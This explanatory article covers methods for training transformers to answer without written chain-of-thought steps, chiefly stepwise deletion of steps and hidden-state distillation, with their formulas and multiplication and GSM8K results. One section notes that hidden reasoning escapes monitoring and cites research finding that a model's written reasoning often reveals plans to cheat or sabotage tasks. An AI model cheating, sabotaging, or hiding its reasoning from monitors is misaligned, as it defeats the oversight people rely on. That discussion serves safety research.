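# Training Transformers to Internalize Chain-of-Thought Steps

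## What does it mean for a transformer to internalize its reasoning steps?

A language model is a program that continues text. It usually does better on a hard problem if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before answering. These steps are slow to produce, and since 2023 several groups have trained models to internalize them. This further training changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model directly gives answers it used to reach through many written steps.

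### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, and the limits of internalization come largely from how a transformer produces text. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in most of the arithmetic research, single digits. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, had 96 layers.

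Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the passage through the layers as a running sum. At every layer each token has a vector, its hidden state, and the layer adds to it twice. The attention block brings in information from elsewhere in the text. For the token at position *i* it gives a weight to every position up to and including *i*, takes the weighted sum of their (transformed) hidden states, and adds that sum to the hidden state of token *i*. Later positions play no part. The feed-forward block then works on each position alone: it passes the hidden state through two matrices with a nonlinear function between them and adds the result back. If $x_i^l$ is the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*, one layer computes

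$$m_i = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = m_i + \mathrm{FeedForward}(m_i).$$

After the last layer, another matrix turns the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. One run from the bottom layer to the top is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model appends each new token to the text and runs another forward pass to produce the next one.

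A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can do only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and, by attention, across to later tokens, but it cannot move back down. If layer 40 works out that a partial product is 6, layer 10 cannot use the 6. Once the model writes "6", however, the digit enters the next pass at the bottom, where every layer can use it, and it stays in the text for all later passes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare this to working memory and point out that the chain of thought is the only channel in a transformer from later layers back to earlier ones. Each written token therefore gives the model another pass through all its layers and a place to keep a result. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity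 of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make the same point that a transformer can do a vast amount of work in parallel, but only a limited amount in series unless it writes things down.

### Three ways to train on the same sum

A schoolchild can work out 12 × 3 by adding 2 × 3 = 6 and 10 × 3 = 30 to get 36. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to distinguish three training regimes, with *x* for the question (12 × 3), *z* for the steps (6 + 30) and *y* for the answer (36).

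With no CoT, every training example consists of the question and the answer, and the model has to find some way straight from 12 × 3 to 36. It fits the probability $P(y \mid x)$. With explicit CoT, the examples contain the steps too and the finished model writes them, 6 + 30 first and then 36. That replaces one hard prediction with two easier ones, $P(z \mid x)$ and $P(y \mid x, z)$. Implicit CoT lies in between: the steps are available during training, yet the finished model writes 36 without them. Deng and colleagues put the idea as

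$$P(y \mid x) \approx \int P(\hat z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, \hat z)\, d\hat z,$$

where $\hat z$ stands for whatever the hidden states hold in place of the written steps. The formula expresses an intention. Nothing in it guarantees that a 6 and a 30 turn up anywhere inside the network.

Implicit CoT and no CoT models both take 12 × 3 as input and output 36 without writing intermediate steps. They differ in how their weights were trained. Even when a model answers directly, it uses one forward pass per digit, so it can keep computing while it writes the answer. The product of two nine-digit numbers, for example, has up to eighteen digits. Implicit CoT removes the forward passes between the question and the first digit of the answer.

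Written reasoning steps can help a model even if they are removed by the end of training. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) explains this by the two jobs the steps do at different times. During training, they are supervision. An example that contains only 12 × 3 and 36 doesn't show how to reach the answer, while the partial products 6 and 30 are targets the model can hit separately and then combine. When the trained model answers a question, the steps are a scratchpad. Hidden states can replace the scratchpad if the network is large enough to hold the work. The supervision needs no replacement because the model only needs it during training.

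Both founding methods rely on this observation. Stepwise internalization deletes the written steps a few tokens at a time as training continues. Hidden-state distillation trains a student model on the internal activations of a teacher model that still writes out its reasoning.

### An exact definition

Talk of moving steps into the weights leaves open what would count as success. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, offer a definition. Write $h_\theta$ for a model with weights $\theta$, treated as a function from a text to the next token, and $P(h_\theta)$ for a slower procedure that calls the model, perhaps many times. For chain of thought the slow procedure is: run the model on *x*, append the token it produces, run it again, *T* times in all, and keep only the last token. A new setting of the weights, $\theta'$, internalizes the procedure if

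$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{Time}(h_{\theta'}, x) < \mathrm{Time}(P(h_\theta), x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Internalizing a slow procedure means that the same kind of model, with different weights, gives the same output as the procedure on every input, in less time. For chain of thought, the time condition is met automatically. If a pass over *n* tokens takes time *r*(*n*), the new model needs *r*(|*x*|), where |*x*| is the length of the question, while the old one needs at least *r*(|*x*|) + *r*(|*x*| + 1) + … + *r*(|*x*| + *T* − 1).

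The weights before and after internalization must belong to the same class of models. Tsilivis and colleagues use this condition to distinguish internalization from distillation in general, which may transfer knowledge from one class of model to another. They compare internalization to a learner driver who at first thinks about each pedal and later drives without thinking about them, using the same brain throughout. The definition also applies outside language. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, trained its network to match the moves chosen by a slow tree search that used the network. A model that has internalized its written steps must give the answer those steps lead to, even when that answer is wrong.

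Agreement on every input is a strict requirement because it covers questions longer or stranger than any in the training data. Tsilivis and colleagues' own trained models do not meet it. They had small transformers simulate machines that step from state to state, such as a counter that adds up numbers and wraps round at *n*. After internalization, the models were often perfect on new sequences of the kind they had trained on. On sequences drawn in a different way, they did worse than models that wrote out each state, so the fast and slow versions cannot agree everywhere. Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that exact agreement is possible in at least one case, a simplified one-layer transformer that computes whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits is odd or even.

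For practical use, they add a looser definition: the new weights count as having internalized the reasoning if their average error, under a chosen measure and distribution of test questions, is within some small ε of the slow procedure's. This is close to what experimenters measure, but it allows more than disagreement on rare inputs. Two systems that each get 95% of the questions right satisfy it even if they fail on different questions. A high score on held-out test problems is therefore evidence of internalization only in the looser sense.

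### Latent steps, filler tokens and direct answers

Several other techniques also remove written reasoning, and the literature uses their names inconsistently. The closest to implicit CoT is latent CoT, best known from a method called Coconut. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token. This keeps the extra forward passes and the route from the top layer back to the bottom, both of which are absent in implicit CoT. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) also distinguishes methods that feed continuous states back into the model from methods that absorb the steps without adding latent tokens.

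Other papers use the terms differently. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) uses "implicit chain-of-thought" for gradually replacing steps with latent "thinking tokens", which is latent CoT. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) counts any multi-step reasoning without visible steps as implicit, including reasoning with latent tokens. The narrower usage, in which a model learns to carry the steps in its ordinary hidden states, comes from Deng and colleagues, and *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows it.

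Filler tokens are meaningless symbols, typically a row of dots, placed between the question and the answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether any three entries in a list sum to zero, adding digit by digit and ignoring carries. It succeeded every time with dots and failed without them. The dots give the model more positions to compute in parallel, and attention can collect the results. But the dots are the same whatever the upper layers compute, so they can't feed those results back to the lower layers.

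Pfau and colleagues found that their model learned to use filler dots only when its training included worked steps of a special, parallel kind, and commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from them. More recently, *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler helped two large open models that had not been trained to use it. On chained equations, it raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. The paper also found that when DeepSeek V3 writes out its steps, each intermediate value appears in the hidden states just before the model writes it. Over filler, the values form in the same order of depth as in a single pass, but spread across the dots. Filler therefore extends a single pass over more positions rather than replacing a chain of passes.

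The last case to distinguish from internalized reasoning is a model that answers directly because it was never given the steps. Papers use the label "no CoT" for two different things. One is a model fine-tuned (trained further for one task) on questions and answers alone. The other is a large commercial model prompted to answer at once, whose general training surely included plenty of worked arithmetic. The first is the fairer baseline for implicit CoT because it uses the same network and the same questions, without the steps.

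### The two standard tests

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks that Deng and colleagues chose in 2023. One is K×K multiplication, in which the model multiplies two K-digit numbers. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. The digits are written lowest first, so 12 × 34 becomes 2 1 × 4 3, which lets the model produce the answer in the order that carries arise. The written steps are the partial products and their running sums. Experimenters like the task because they can generate as many new problems as they need and make them harder by raising K. Each question also has only one correct chain of steps.

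GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems in English. In a typical problem, Asumi has 30 books on history and 25 on literature, and the model must find the total. The model has to work out from the wording which calculation to do, and the steps are no longer unique, since 30 + 25 and 25 + 30 are both correct. The original training set has only about 7,000 problems, too few for the method of the 2023 paper, so Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 400,000 more in the same format and kept 378,000 after cleaning. They still tested on the original test problems, and again counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected final answer.

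Deng and colleagues (2024) list the length of a typical problem in each test set:

| Task | Tokens in the question | Tokens in the written steps | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 multiplication | 9 | 46 | 9 |
| 5×5 multiplication | 11 | 74 | 11 |
| 7×7 multiplication | 15 | 148 | 15 |
| 9×9 multiplication | 19 | 246 | 19 |
| GSM8K | 53 | 24 | 2 |

### Speed against a readable trace

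The main reasons to internalize reasoning are speed and cost. To multiply two nine-digit numbers, the model writes 246 tokens of working and then a 19-token answer. Deng, Choi and Shieber found that GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million weights, ran at 9% of its direct-answer speed when it wrote out the steps. The objection is that a model reasoning in its hidden states leaves no text for people to monitor. Korbak and colleagues, a group of more than forty researchers from AI companies, government institutes and universities, want developers to monitor written reasoning because, when a model cheats on a task or sabotages it, the reasoning text often contains the plan. The concern extends beyond models deliberately trained to internalize their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that tests before release indicate that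 several of the properties this monitoring depends on are already weakening.

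## How does gradually deleting the written steps work?

Deng, Choi and Shieber recovered the speed of direct answers by gradually removing the written steps during training. Their method, stepwise internalization, starts with a model that already solves the task by writing out its steps. Training then continues on the same kind of problem with the first token of each chain removed, then the second, and so on until each example contains only a question and an answer. Deng and Shieber had introduced hidden-state distillation with other colleagues the year before, and they offered deletion as a simpler alternative that needs no teacher and adds nothing to the network.

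### The loss and the schedule

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct next token more probable. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text. It reaches zero only when the model is certain of every correct token. For a question *x* with steps $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and answer *y*, explicit CoT training minimises

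$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{1:m} \mid x).$$

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this loss is a sum with one term for each token of the steps and one for each token of the answer. Stepwise internalization cuts the first $s(t)$ tokens out of the steps and trains on what is left:

$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{1+\min(s(t),m):m} \mid x),$$

where *t* counts the updates to the weights. The deleted tokens drop out of the sum. They also leave the text, so the model cannot read them when it predicts what follows. The minimum in the formula takes care of chains of different lengths: once $s(t)$ passes the length *m* of a chain, that chain is empty and the example trains direct answering only.

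The number of deleted tokens grows linearly,

$$s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta \frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor,$$

where *T* is the number of updates in an epoch (one pass through the training set) and Δ is the number of tokens to delete per epoch. The half-brackets round down, so $s(t)$ rises one token at a time. For multiplication Deng, Choi and Shieber set Δ to 8. They trained on 808,000 problems and used 32 of them in each update. An epoch therefore took 25,250 updates, and one token vanished about every 3,156 updates, or every 101,000 problems. The schedule runs on a clock, and the next token goes whether or not the model has adjusted to losing the last one. A rule that waits for the loss to fall below some threshold would also have fitted the method, but they chose the clock for simplicity.

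### A small example and a real one

To multiply 12 by 34, the model adds 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. With the digits written lowest first, the steps become 8 4 + 0 6 3 and the answer 8 0 4. Deng, Choi and Shieber use this sum to illustrate the stages:

| Stage | Question | Steps still in the text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
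| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

The middle digit of the answer is 0 because the 4 of 48 and the 6 of 360 add up to 10, and the carried 1 turns the 3 into a 4. At stage 0 the model can read both the 4 and the 6 in its own text. From stage 2 the 4 is missing, so the model has to work it out from the question, but it can still read the 6. From stage 5 the 6 is missing too. Each stage removes only one token and leaves the rest of the training text unchanged, so the model never has to learn the whole sum at once.

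Chains in the experiments are longer because they also keep running totals. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives 8331 × 5015 as an example from the 4×4 task. The chain starts with 8331 × 5 = 41,655, adds 8331 × 10 = 83,310 and puts the total, 124,965, in brackets. The next digit of 5015 is 0, so the chain adds a row of zeros and repeats the total. It ends with 8331 × 5000 = 41,655,000, and the model then writes the answer. Each digit, plus sign and bracket is a token, so the chain is 46 tokens long.

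In this chain, the first epoch of deletion removes 41,655, the plus sign and the first two digits of the next product, because the schedule goes by token count, regardless of where steps begin and end. After two and a half epochs, both products and their first total are gone. Apart from the zeros, the first number left is the repeat of that total, 124,965, which the model has to produce without having written either product.

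### Results on multiplication

In the main test, Deng, Choi and Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 12 layers, separately for each problem size and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems. The table gives the share of products with every digit right. The last column gives the speed of the model that writes its steps as a fraction of the speed of one that answers directly.

| Task | Tokens in the steps | No CoT | Stepwise internalization | Explicit CoT | Speed of explicit CoT |
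|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 46 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 5×5 | 74 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 7×7 | 148 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 9×9 | 246 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

On 9×9 the internalized model gave up one point of accuracy and ran 11 times faster than the model that wrote its steps.

Memorization cannot explain these scores. The training set covers only about 1% of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers. Extra training time is a more plausible explanation, because a model that goes through dozens of stages sees many examples. Bai and colleagues partly checked this by training a much smaller network on 4×4 problems with no steps. Its accuracy levelled off at about 1% after 13 epochs and was no higher after 60.

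Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the chains get longer, and 9×9 scored higher than 5×5 or 7×7. With 1,000 test problems, the standard error on a score of 0.95 is about 0.7 percentage points, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain a four-point gap. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause, since two 9×9 runs differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and one succeeded while the other failed.

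How impressive the results are depends on the comparison. GPT-4, the strongest outside model in the 2024 tests, got 4% of 4×4 problems right when it answered without written steps, but it had seen only five examples in its prompt and had no training on the task. MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic, is a closer match. Without steps, its 100-million-weight version, about the size of GPT-2 Small, got 56% of 5×5 problems right, and its 2-billion-weight version got 90%. Direct training can also do better than the no-CoT column shows. Deng, Choi and Shieber cite Shen and colleagues (2023), who taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by training it on a mix of easy and hard problems. That method is specific to arithmetic, while gradual deletion needs no such mix and could in principle be used for any task that comes with written steps.

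The form of the steps made little difference. Deng, Choi and Shieber also tried a chain that adds the partial products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, until one total remains. They hoped a shorter procedure would be easier to internalize. The model trained on this chain scored 0.95 on 9×9-digit multiplication.

### Keeping the training stable

Training is unstable even with the full method. On 7×7, accuracy on the validation problems (held-out problems used to track training) fluctuated and at one point dropped to zero before recovering. Deng, Choi and Shieber found two causes of instability and added a remedy for each.

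One cause is the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in a weight. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and it makes smaller updates where the squares have been large. When a token is removed, the loss changes abruptly, but the averages still reflect the old loss. If the model had nearly mastered the previous stage, its recent gradients were small, so AdamW makes the first updates of the new stage too large. Resetting the optimizer each time another token is removed fixes this by clearing both averages. On 9×9, that means 246 resets.

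The other cause is the jump in difficulty. A model may fit the data perfectly with *s* tokens deleted and still do badly with *s* + 1 deleted, because it has never met a chain that short. Removal smoothing lets it practise in advance. The method adds a small random number *o* to the scheduled number of deletions,

$$s^*(t) = s(t) + o, \qquad P(o) \propto e^{-\lambda o}, \qquad o = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

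A large λ makes extra deletions rare, and an infinite λ prevents them. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the probability of deleting $o$ extra tokens is $P(o) = (1 - e^{-\lambda})\,e^{-\lambda o}$. Deng, Choi and Shieber used λ = 4, which deletes no extra tokens 98.2% of the time, one 1.8% of the time, and two or more about 0.03% of the time. A stage lasts for about 101,000 problems, so the model still trains on about 1,850 examples from later stages before the next token is removed.

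To test whether these remedies matter, they removed each in turn and trained on 7×7 again. Without smoothing, accuracy fell to zero once the schedule had removed about 50 of the 148 tokens. Without the optimizer resets, it collapsed after about 100. Accuracy never recovered in either case. The evidence is limited to one training curve per variant on one task, and the 9×9 runs show that changing the seed alone can greatly affect the result. The curves show that training can collapse when either remedy is missing, but not how often it does.

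### Why deletion starts at the left

In a third variant, Deng, Choi and Shieber deleted tokens from the end of the chain instead of the beginning, and accuracy was much worse. They suspect this is because the model has fewer positions in which to compute a missing late step. Later steps depend on earlier ones. In the chain for 8331 × 5015, for example, the model can't work out a total until it has the products that go into it. It has to write the remaining early steps first, which leaves only the few positions between the end of the chain and the answer for the missing step. An early step depends only on the question, so the model can spread that work over the question's tokens, starting as soon as it has read the digits it needs.

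Tsilivis and colleagues found the same effect in their small transformers that simulate counters, but they explain it differently. A counter's chain lists the running total after each number. When totals are deleted from the left, the model must add several numbers at once to write the first remaining total. When they are deleted from the right, it must do so to write the answer. The arithmetic is equally hard either way. In both cases the feed-forward block, which has the same weights at every position, must learn to add one number at most positions and many at one position, and to tell from the position which to do. Left deletion keeps the hard sum at the first output position, while right deletion moves it at every stage, so the block must keep adjusting to a new position.

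On counters that wrap round at 3, 5 and 7, left deletion reached more than 95% accuracy on new sequences in about a third of runs, and right deletion did so in none. This is stronger evidence for deleting from the left than the single curve from 2024, but it doesn't settle which explanation is correct, because both fit the result. Both groups present their explanations as intuition. One test would be to repeat the comparison in a network that doesn't tie its computation to absolute positions in this way. Tsilivis and colleagues expect that the gap might disappear in mixture-of-experts models, which contain several feed-forward blocks and choose between them for each token, but they report no such run.

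A third order of deletion thins the chain evenly. At stage *t* it keeps only every *t*-th total, so the amount the model must compute between written totals grows by the same amount throughout the chain. In single-layer networks, this worked better than deleting from the left.

### What a long chain costs

The method lengthens training in proportion to the length of the chain. At 8 tokens per epoch, deleting the 46 tokens of a 4×4 problem takes about 6 epochs, and deleting the 148 tokens of a 7×7 problem takes about 19. The 246 tokens of a 9×9 problem take nearly 31 epochs, so the model goes through about 25 million examples before it trains on questions and answers alone. Deng, Choi and Shieber ran each experiment on a single Nvidia H100 and stopped it after 200 epochs or 24 hours, whichever came first.

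Deleting tokens faster would save time, but training on 7×7 multiplication failed to converge when removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8. Slower deletion is safer but takes longer. The chain's length grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, since a K-digit multiplier gives K partial products of roughly K digits each. The paper gives this rate in one place but elsewhere calls the growth exponential, which overstates the problem. Its token counts rise a little over fivefold between 4×4 and 9×9, about what quadratic growth would give. Even so, a chain of 10,000 tokens would take 1,250 epochs to delete at 8 tokens per epoch.

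Some of that training is still useful if the run stops early. A model from the middle of the schedule writes only the tail of its chain, so it is faster than explicit CoT, and it is often still accurate. Even on multiplication of two 11-digit numbers, where full internalization failed, these models offered a useful compromise between speed and accuracy.

### What later work changed

Later researchers kept the gradual deletion but changed almost everything else about the method. Bai and colleagues wanted a network small enough to analyze, so they trained a 2-layer model from scratch on 80,800 problems, a tenth of the original data. They still deleted 8 tokens per epoch, and the model reached 100% accuracy on 4×4 multiplication after 13 epochs. A 46-token chain is gone after about 6 epochs at that rate, so roughly half of the training took place with no steps left.

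The pace of deletion has varied more than any other part of the method. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) applies the method to two other problems, evaluating expressions and deciding whether points in a graph are connected. It deletes 16 tokens per stage while the chain is longer than 128 tokens, then 8 per stage, with 16 epochs of training at each stage. At that pace, deleting a 246-token chain would take about 23 stages, or some 370 epochs. The work in an epoch depends on the dataset, so the gap gives only a rough idea of how cautious later users have been.

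Tsilivis and colleagues gave every stage the same number of updates. They kept the optimizer reset and also shortened the optimizer's memory so that its averages would adapt faster after each deletion. In a separate experiment, on the odd-or-even task from their proof, they dropped the fixed schedule and deleted the next token only when the loss had fallen below a threshold. Deng, Choi and Shieber had left this kind of rule for future work.

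*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gate in a related method that has no written steps to delete. The models read a list of facts and rules and must name the next step of a proof. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right path from a wrong one. Training starts with short lookaheads and raises the limit once the model gets 98% of recent examples exactly right. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights reached a lookahead of 256 when the limit rose by 8 at a time, but got stuck at 128 when it rose by 64 at a time.

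This result suggests a limit to what an adaptive schedule could do for stepwise internalization. A gate keeps training from moving on too soon, but if a jump is too big, the model never qualifies for the next stage. The two methods also mix stages in opposite directions. Removal smoothing adds a few examples from the next stage, while the lookahead training adds easier problems from all earlier stages so the model doesn't forget them.

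Some variants change what happens to the positions of deleted tokens. In the original method, each deletion moves the answer one position to the left, and GPT-2 has to adjust because it attaches a learned vector to each absolute position. Deng, Choi and Shieber tried letting the remaining tokens keep their old position numbers. This made training more stable, but the final accuracy was similar, so they left the variant out of their main experiments. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues replace the deleted tokens with blanks, so the text never gets shorter. The finished model still answers in one pass, but it can compute in the blank positions, much as models can with the filler dots of Pfau and colleagues, so this is not quite the same achievement as answering straight after the question. Huang, Zhu and colleagues also delete steps in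 chunks, each half the size of the one before, which sharply reduces the number of stages. Tsilivis and colleagues found that a random mixture of chain lengths can replace the ordered stages altogether.

Coconut, the latent CoT method, also removes the written steps in stages from left to right, but it replaces them with latent vectors instead of deleting them. According to *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), the original work on GPT-2 added one latent vector per stage and trained for five epochs at each stage, 50 in all. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* needed only one epoch per stage for instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights, which start out more capable. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that replacement is also unstable, with training often collapsing as the number of latent vectors rises, because the vectors grow alike and stop carrying distinct information. They attribute this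 to a lack of supervision for the individual steps.

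## How can a teacher's hidden states be distilled into a student that answers directly?

Stepwise deletion trains only on the text that remains, so the model has to learn hidden states that can replace the missing steps. Hidden-state distillation provides targets for those states. As the teacher writes out its steps, it computes vectors that hold the intermediate results, and the student can learn to produce the same vectors from the question alone.

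Distillation is difficult because the teacher has more positions than the student. If the teacher writes 47 tokens of working, it has hidden states at 47 positions that a student answering directly doesn't have. Methods differ mainly in which of these states they transfer and where in the student they put them.

### Two forerunners from 2022

Context distillation trains the student to match only the teacher's written output, not its hidden states. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) uses two copies of one model. The teacher copy receives detailed instructions and writes its working and an answer. A filter removes the working, and the student copy trains to give the same answer from a much shorter prompt. Both copies start with the same weights, so the training signal comes entirely from the difference in what they read and write. The method moved step-by-step addition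 of 8-digit numbers into the weights, and the skill transferred to other question-answering tasks.

The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each answer token. These carry more information than the answer alone when the teacher spreads its probability over several tokens, but this advantage nearly disappears in exact arithmetic. A teacher that has computed a product correctly puts nearly all its probability on the right digits, so matching it amounts to training on the answers without CoT, which fails on 5×5-digit multiplication.

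*KNIFE* (Chan, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) trains a student to match a teacher's hidden states. It uses T5, a transformer whose encoder reads the input and whose decoder writes the output while attending to the encoder's hidden states. The teacher receives a question followed by a written explanation of the right answer, and the student receives only the question. Training reduces the squared distance between the student's top-layer states and the teacher's.

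To deal with the extra positions, Chan and colleagues stopped the teacher's decoder from attending to the explanation. The decoder can then use only the states at the question's tokens, so any information from the explanation has to pass through those states, and the student has states at the same positions. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a T5 model with 220 million weights scored 61.5% after this training and 57.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on answers. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the explanations among the questions, so it came from the content of the explanations. On another set, ECQA, the distilled model scored 56.1%, below the 62.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues attributed this to ECQA's explanations, which mostly rephrase the question and its answer.

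In KNIFE, people or another model wrote the explanations, and the questions needed few steps. In 2023, Deng and colleagues applied the idea to dozens-of-tokens-long chains of thought that the teacher writes itself.

### One vector per layer

Their teacher is a GPT-2 model trained with explicit CoT. While it writes a chain of *T* tokens through *L* layers, it produces an *L* × *T* grid of hidden states. Write $\mathbf{h}_{l,t}$ for the state at layer *l* and token *t*. For a 4×4 product, GPT-2 Small's grid has 12 rows and 47 columns (counting a marker at the end of the chain), or 564 vectors. Deng and colleagues keep 12 of them, one from each layer. The vector from layer *l* comes from column

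$$t_l = \min(\lfloor 1 + \Delta(l-1) \rfloor,\, T),$$

where Δ sets the spacing between columns. Here Δ has nothing to do with the deletion rate of the stepwise method, which uses the same letter. With $\Delta = (T-1)/(L-1)$ the selection runs in a diagonal from the first token at the bottom layer to the last token at the top. For 12 layers and 47 tokens Δ is about 4.2, and the columns are 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 26, 30, 34, 38, 42 and 47.

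This adaptive spacing worked best on multiplication. On word problems, a fixed spacing did better, with Δ = 2 for the 12-layer model and Δ = 1 for the 24-layer model. Both choices cover roughly the first 24 tokens, the length of a typical chain of equations in the GSM8K test set.

The diagonal gives the student's side of the system a series of gradually harder targets. The first token of the chain is always a separator, so its bottom-layer state is easy to predict from the question. Each later target adds one layer of processing and a few more tokens of the chain. The last target is the top-layer state of the last token, where the teacher should have all the information it needs to begin its answer.

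Deng and colleagues compared this choice with others on 4×4 multiplication, using GPT-2 Small and validation problems:

| Teacher states selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | 100.0% |
| Top row | 84.4% |
| Bottom row | 57.6% |
| First column | 29.9% |

The first column holds every layer's state at the separator, before the teacher has written any step, so it contains only information from the question. Its score is almost the same as the 28.7% that GPT-2 Small reached on the test problems with no CoT. The top row, presumably the last layer, covers the whole chain but requires the student to produce fully processed states from the start. The bottom row also covers the whole chain, but its states have had little processing. The comparison stops at 4×4, so it doesn't show whether the diagonal is still best when a chain is much longer than the number of layers.

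### Training in three steps

The first step trains a student to use the selected vectors. The student is a GPT-2 with as many layers as the teacher. A small trainable network transforms the vector from the teacher's layer *l*, and the result replaces the student's hidden state at layer *l* at the position right after the question. The teacher's weights stay fixed while the student trains to write the answer. At this stage the student depends on a teacher that has the written steps.

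Because the replacement overwrites each layer's state at that position, only the top layer's vector directly affects the prediction of the next token. Later tokens can reach the lower vectors through attention. Deng and colleagues note that this limit does no harm, because the answer can start with a marker token, which gives the first real digit access to all the vectors.

The second step removes the need for the teacher. An emulator, a further transformer of the same depth, receives the question alone and predicts one vector per layer at the position that follows it. With $\mathbf{v}_l$ for the teacher's selected vector at layer *l* and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_l$ for the emulator's prediction, training minimises the squared error

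$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert \mathbf{v}_l - \hat{\mathbf{v}}_l \rVert^2.$$

The emulator computes these vectors layer by layer in a single pass, instead of one token at a time as the teacher did. States in higher layers tend to be larger, so Deng and colleagues first normalize every vector to mean zero and standard deviation one to keep training stable.

In the third step, they plug the emulator's predictions into the student and train the joined system on questions and answers alone to write the right answer. The vectors no longer have to match the teacher's values, so the system can drift towards any internal procedure that gives better answers.

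For 5×5 multiplication the student trained for 40 epochs, the emulator for 30 and the joined system for 10.

### Two valid routes to one answer

Squared error works when a question has only one correct chain, as in the multiplication task. It fails when there are several. In the problem about Asumi's books, the teacher may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and its hidden state will differ. Call the two states **a** and **b**, and suppose each occurs half the time. The emulator has only the question to go on, so it must give one vector $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ for both cases. Its expected loss is

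$$\tfrac12\lVert \mathbf{a}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\lVert \mathbf{b}-\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert^2 = \left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{v}} - \tfrac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{2}\right\rVert^2 + \tfrac14\lVert \mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\rVert^2.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the emulator, and the first is smallest when $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the midpoint of **a** and **b**. So the best possible emulator predicts a state that the teacher never has and that corresponds to neither sum.

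Deng and colleagues fixed this by having the emulator predict a mixture. At each layer, it predicts a probability $P(c)$ and a separate vector for each of many components *c*. The vector for component *c* is $f(\mathbf{e}_l, c)$, where $\mathbf{e}_l$ is the emulator's internal state at layer *l* and *f* is a small network. One component can then fit **a** and another **b**.

When they fitted the mixture directly, only a few components came into use. So they gave the components labels. There is one component for each token in the vocabulary, and the correct component at layer *l* is whichever token $z_{t_l}$ the teacher wrote at position $t_l$. If the teacher wrote 30 + 25, the component for "30" trains towards **a**. If it wrote 25 + 30, the component for "25" trains towards **b**. The loss becomes

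$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[ \tfrac12 \lVert \mathbf{v}_l - f(\mathbf{e}_l, z_{t_l}) \rVert^2 - \log P(c_l = z_{t_l}) \right].$$

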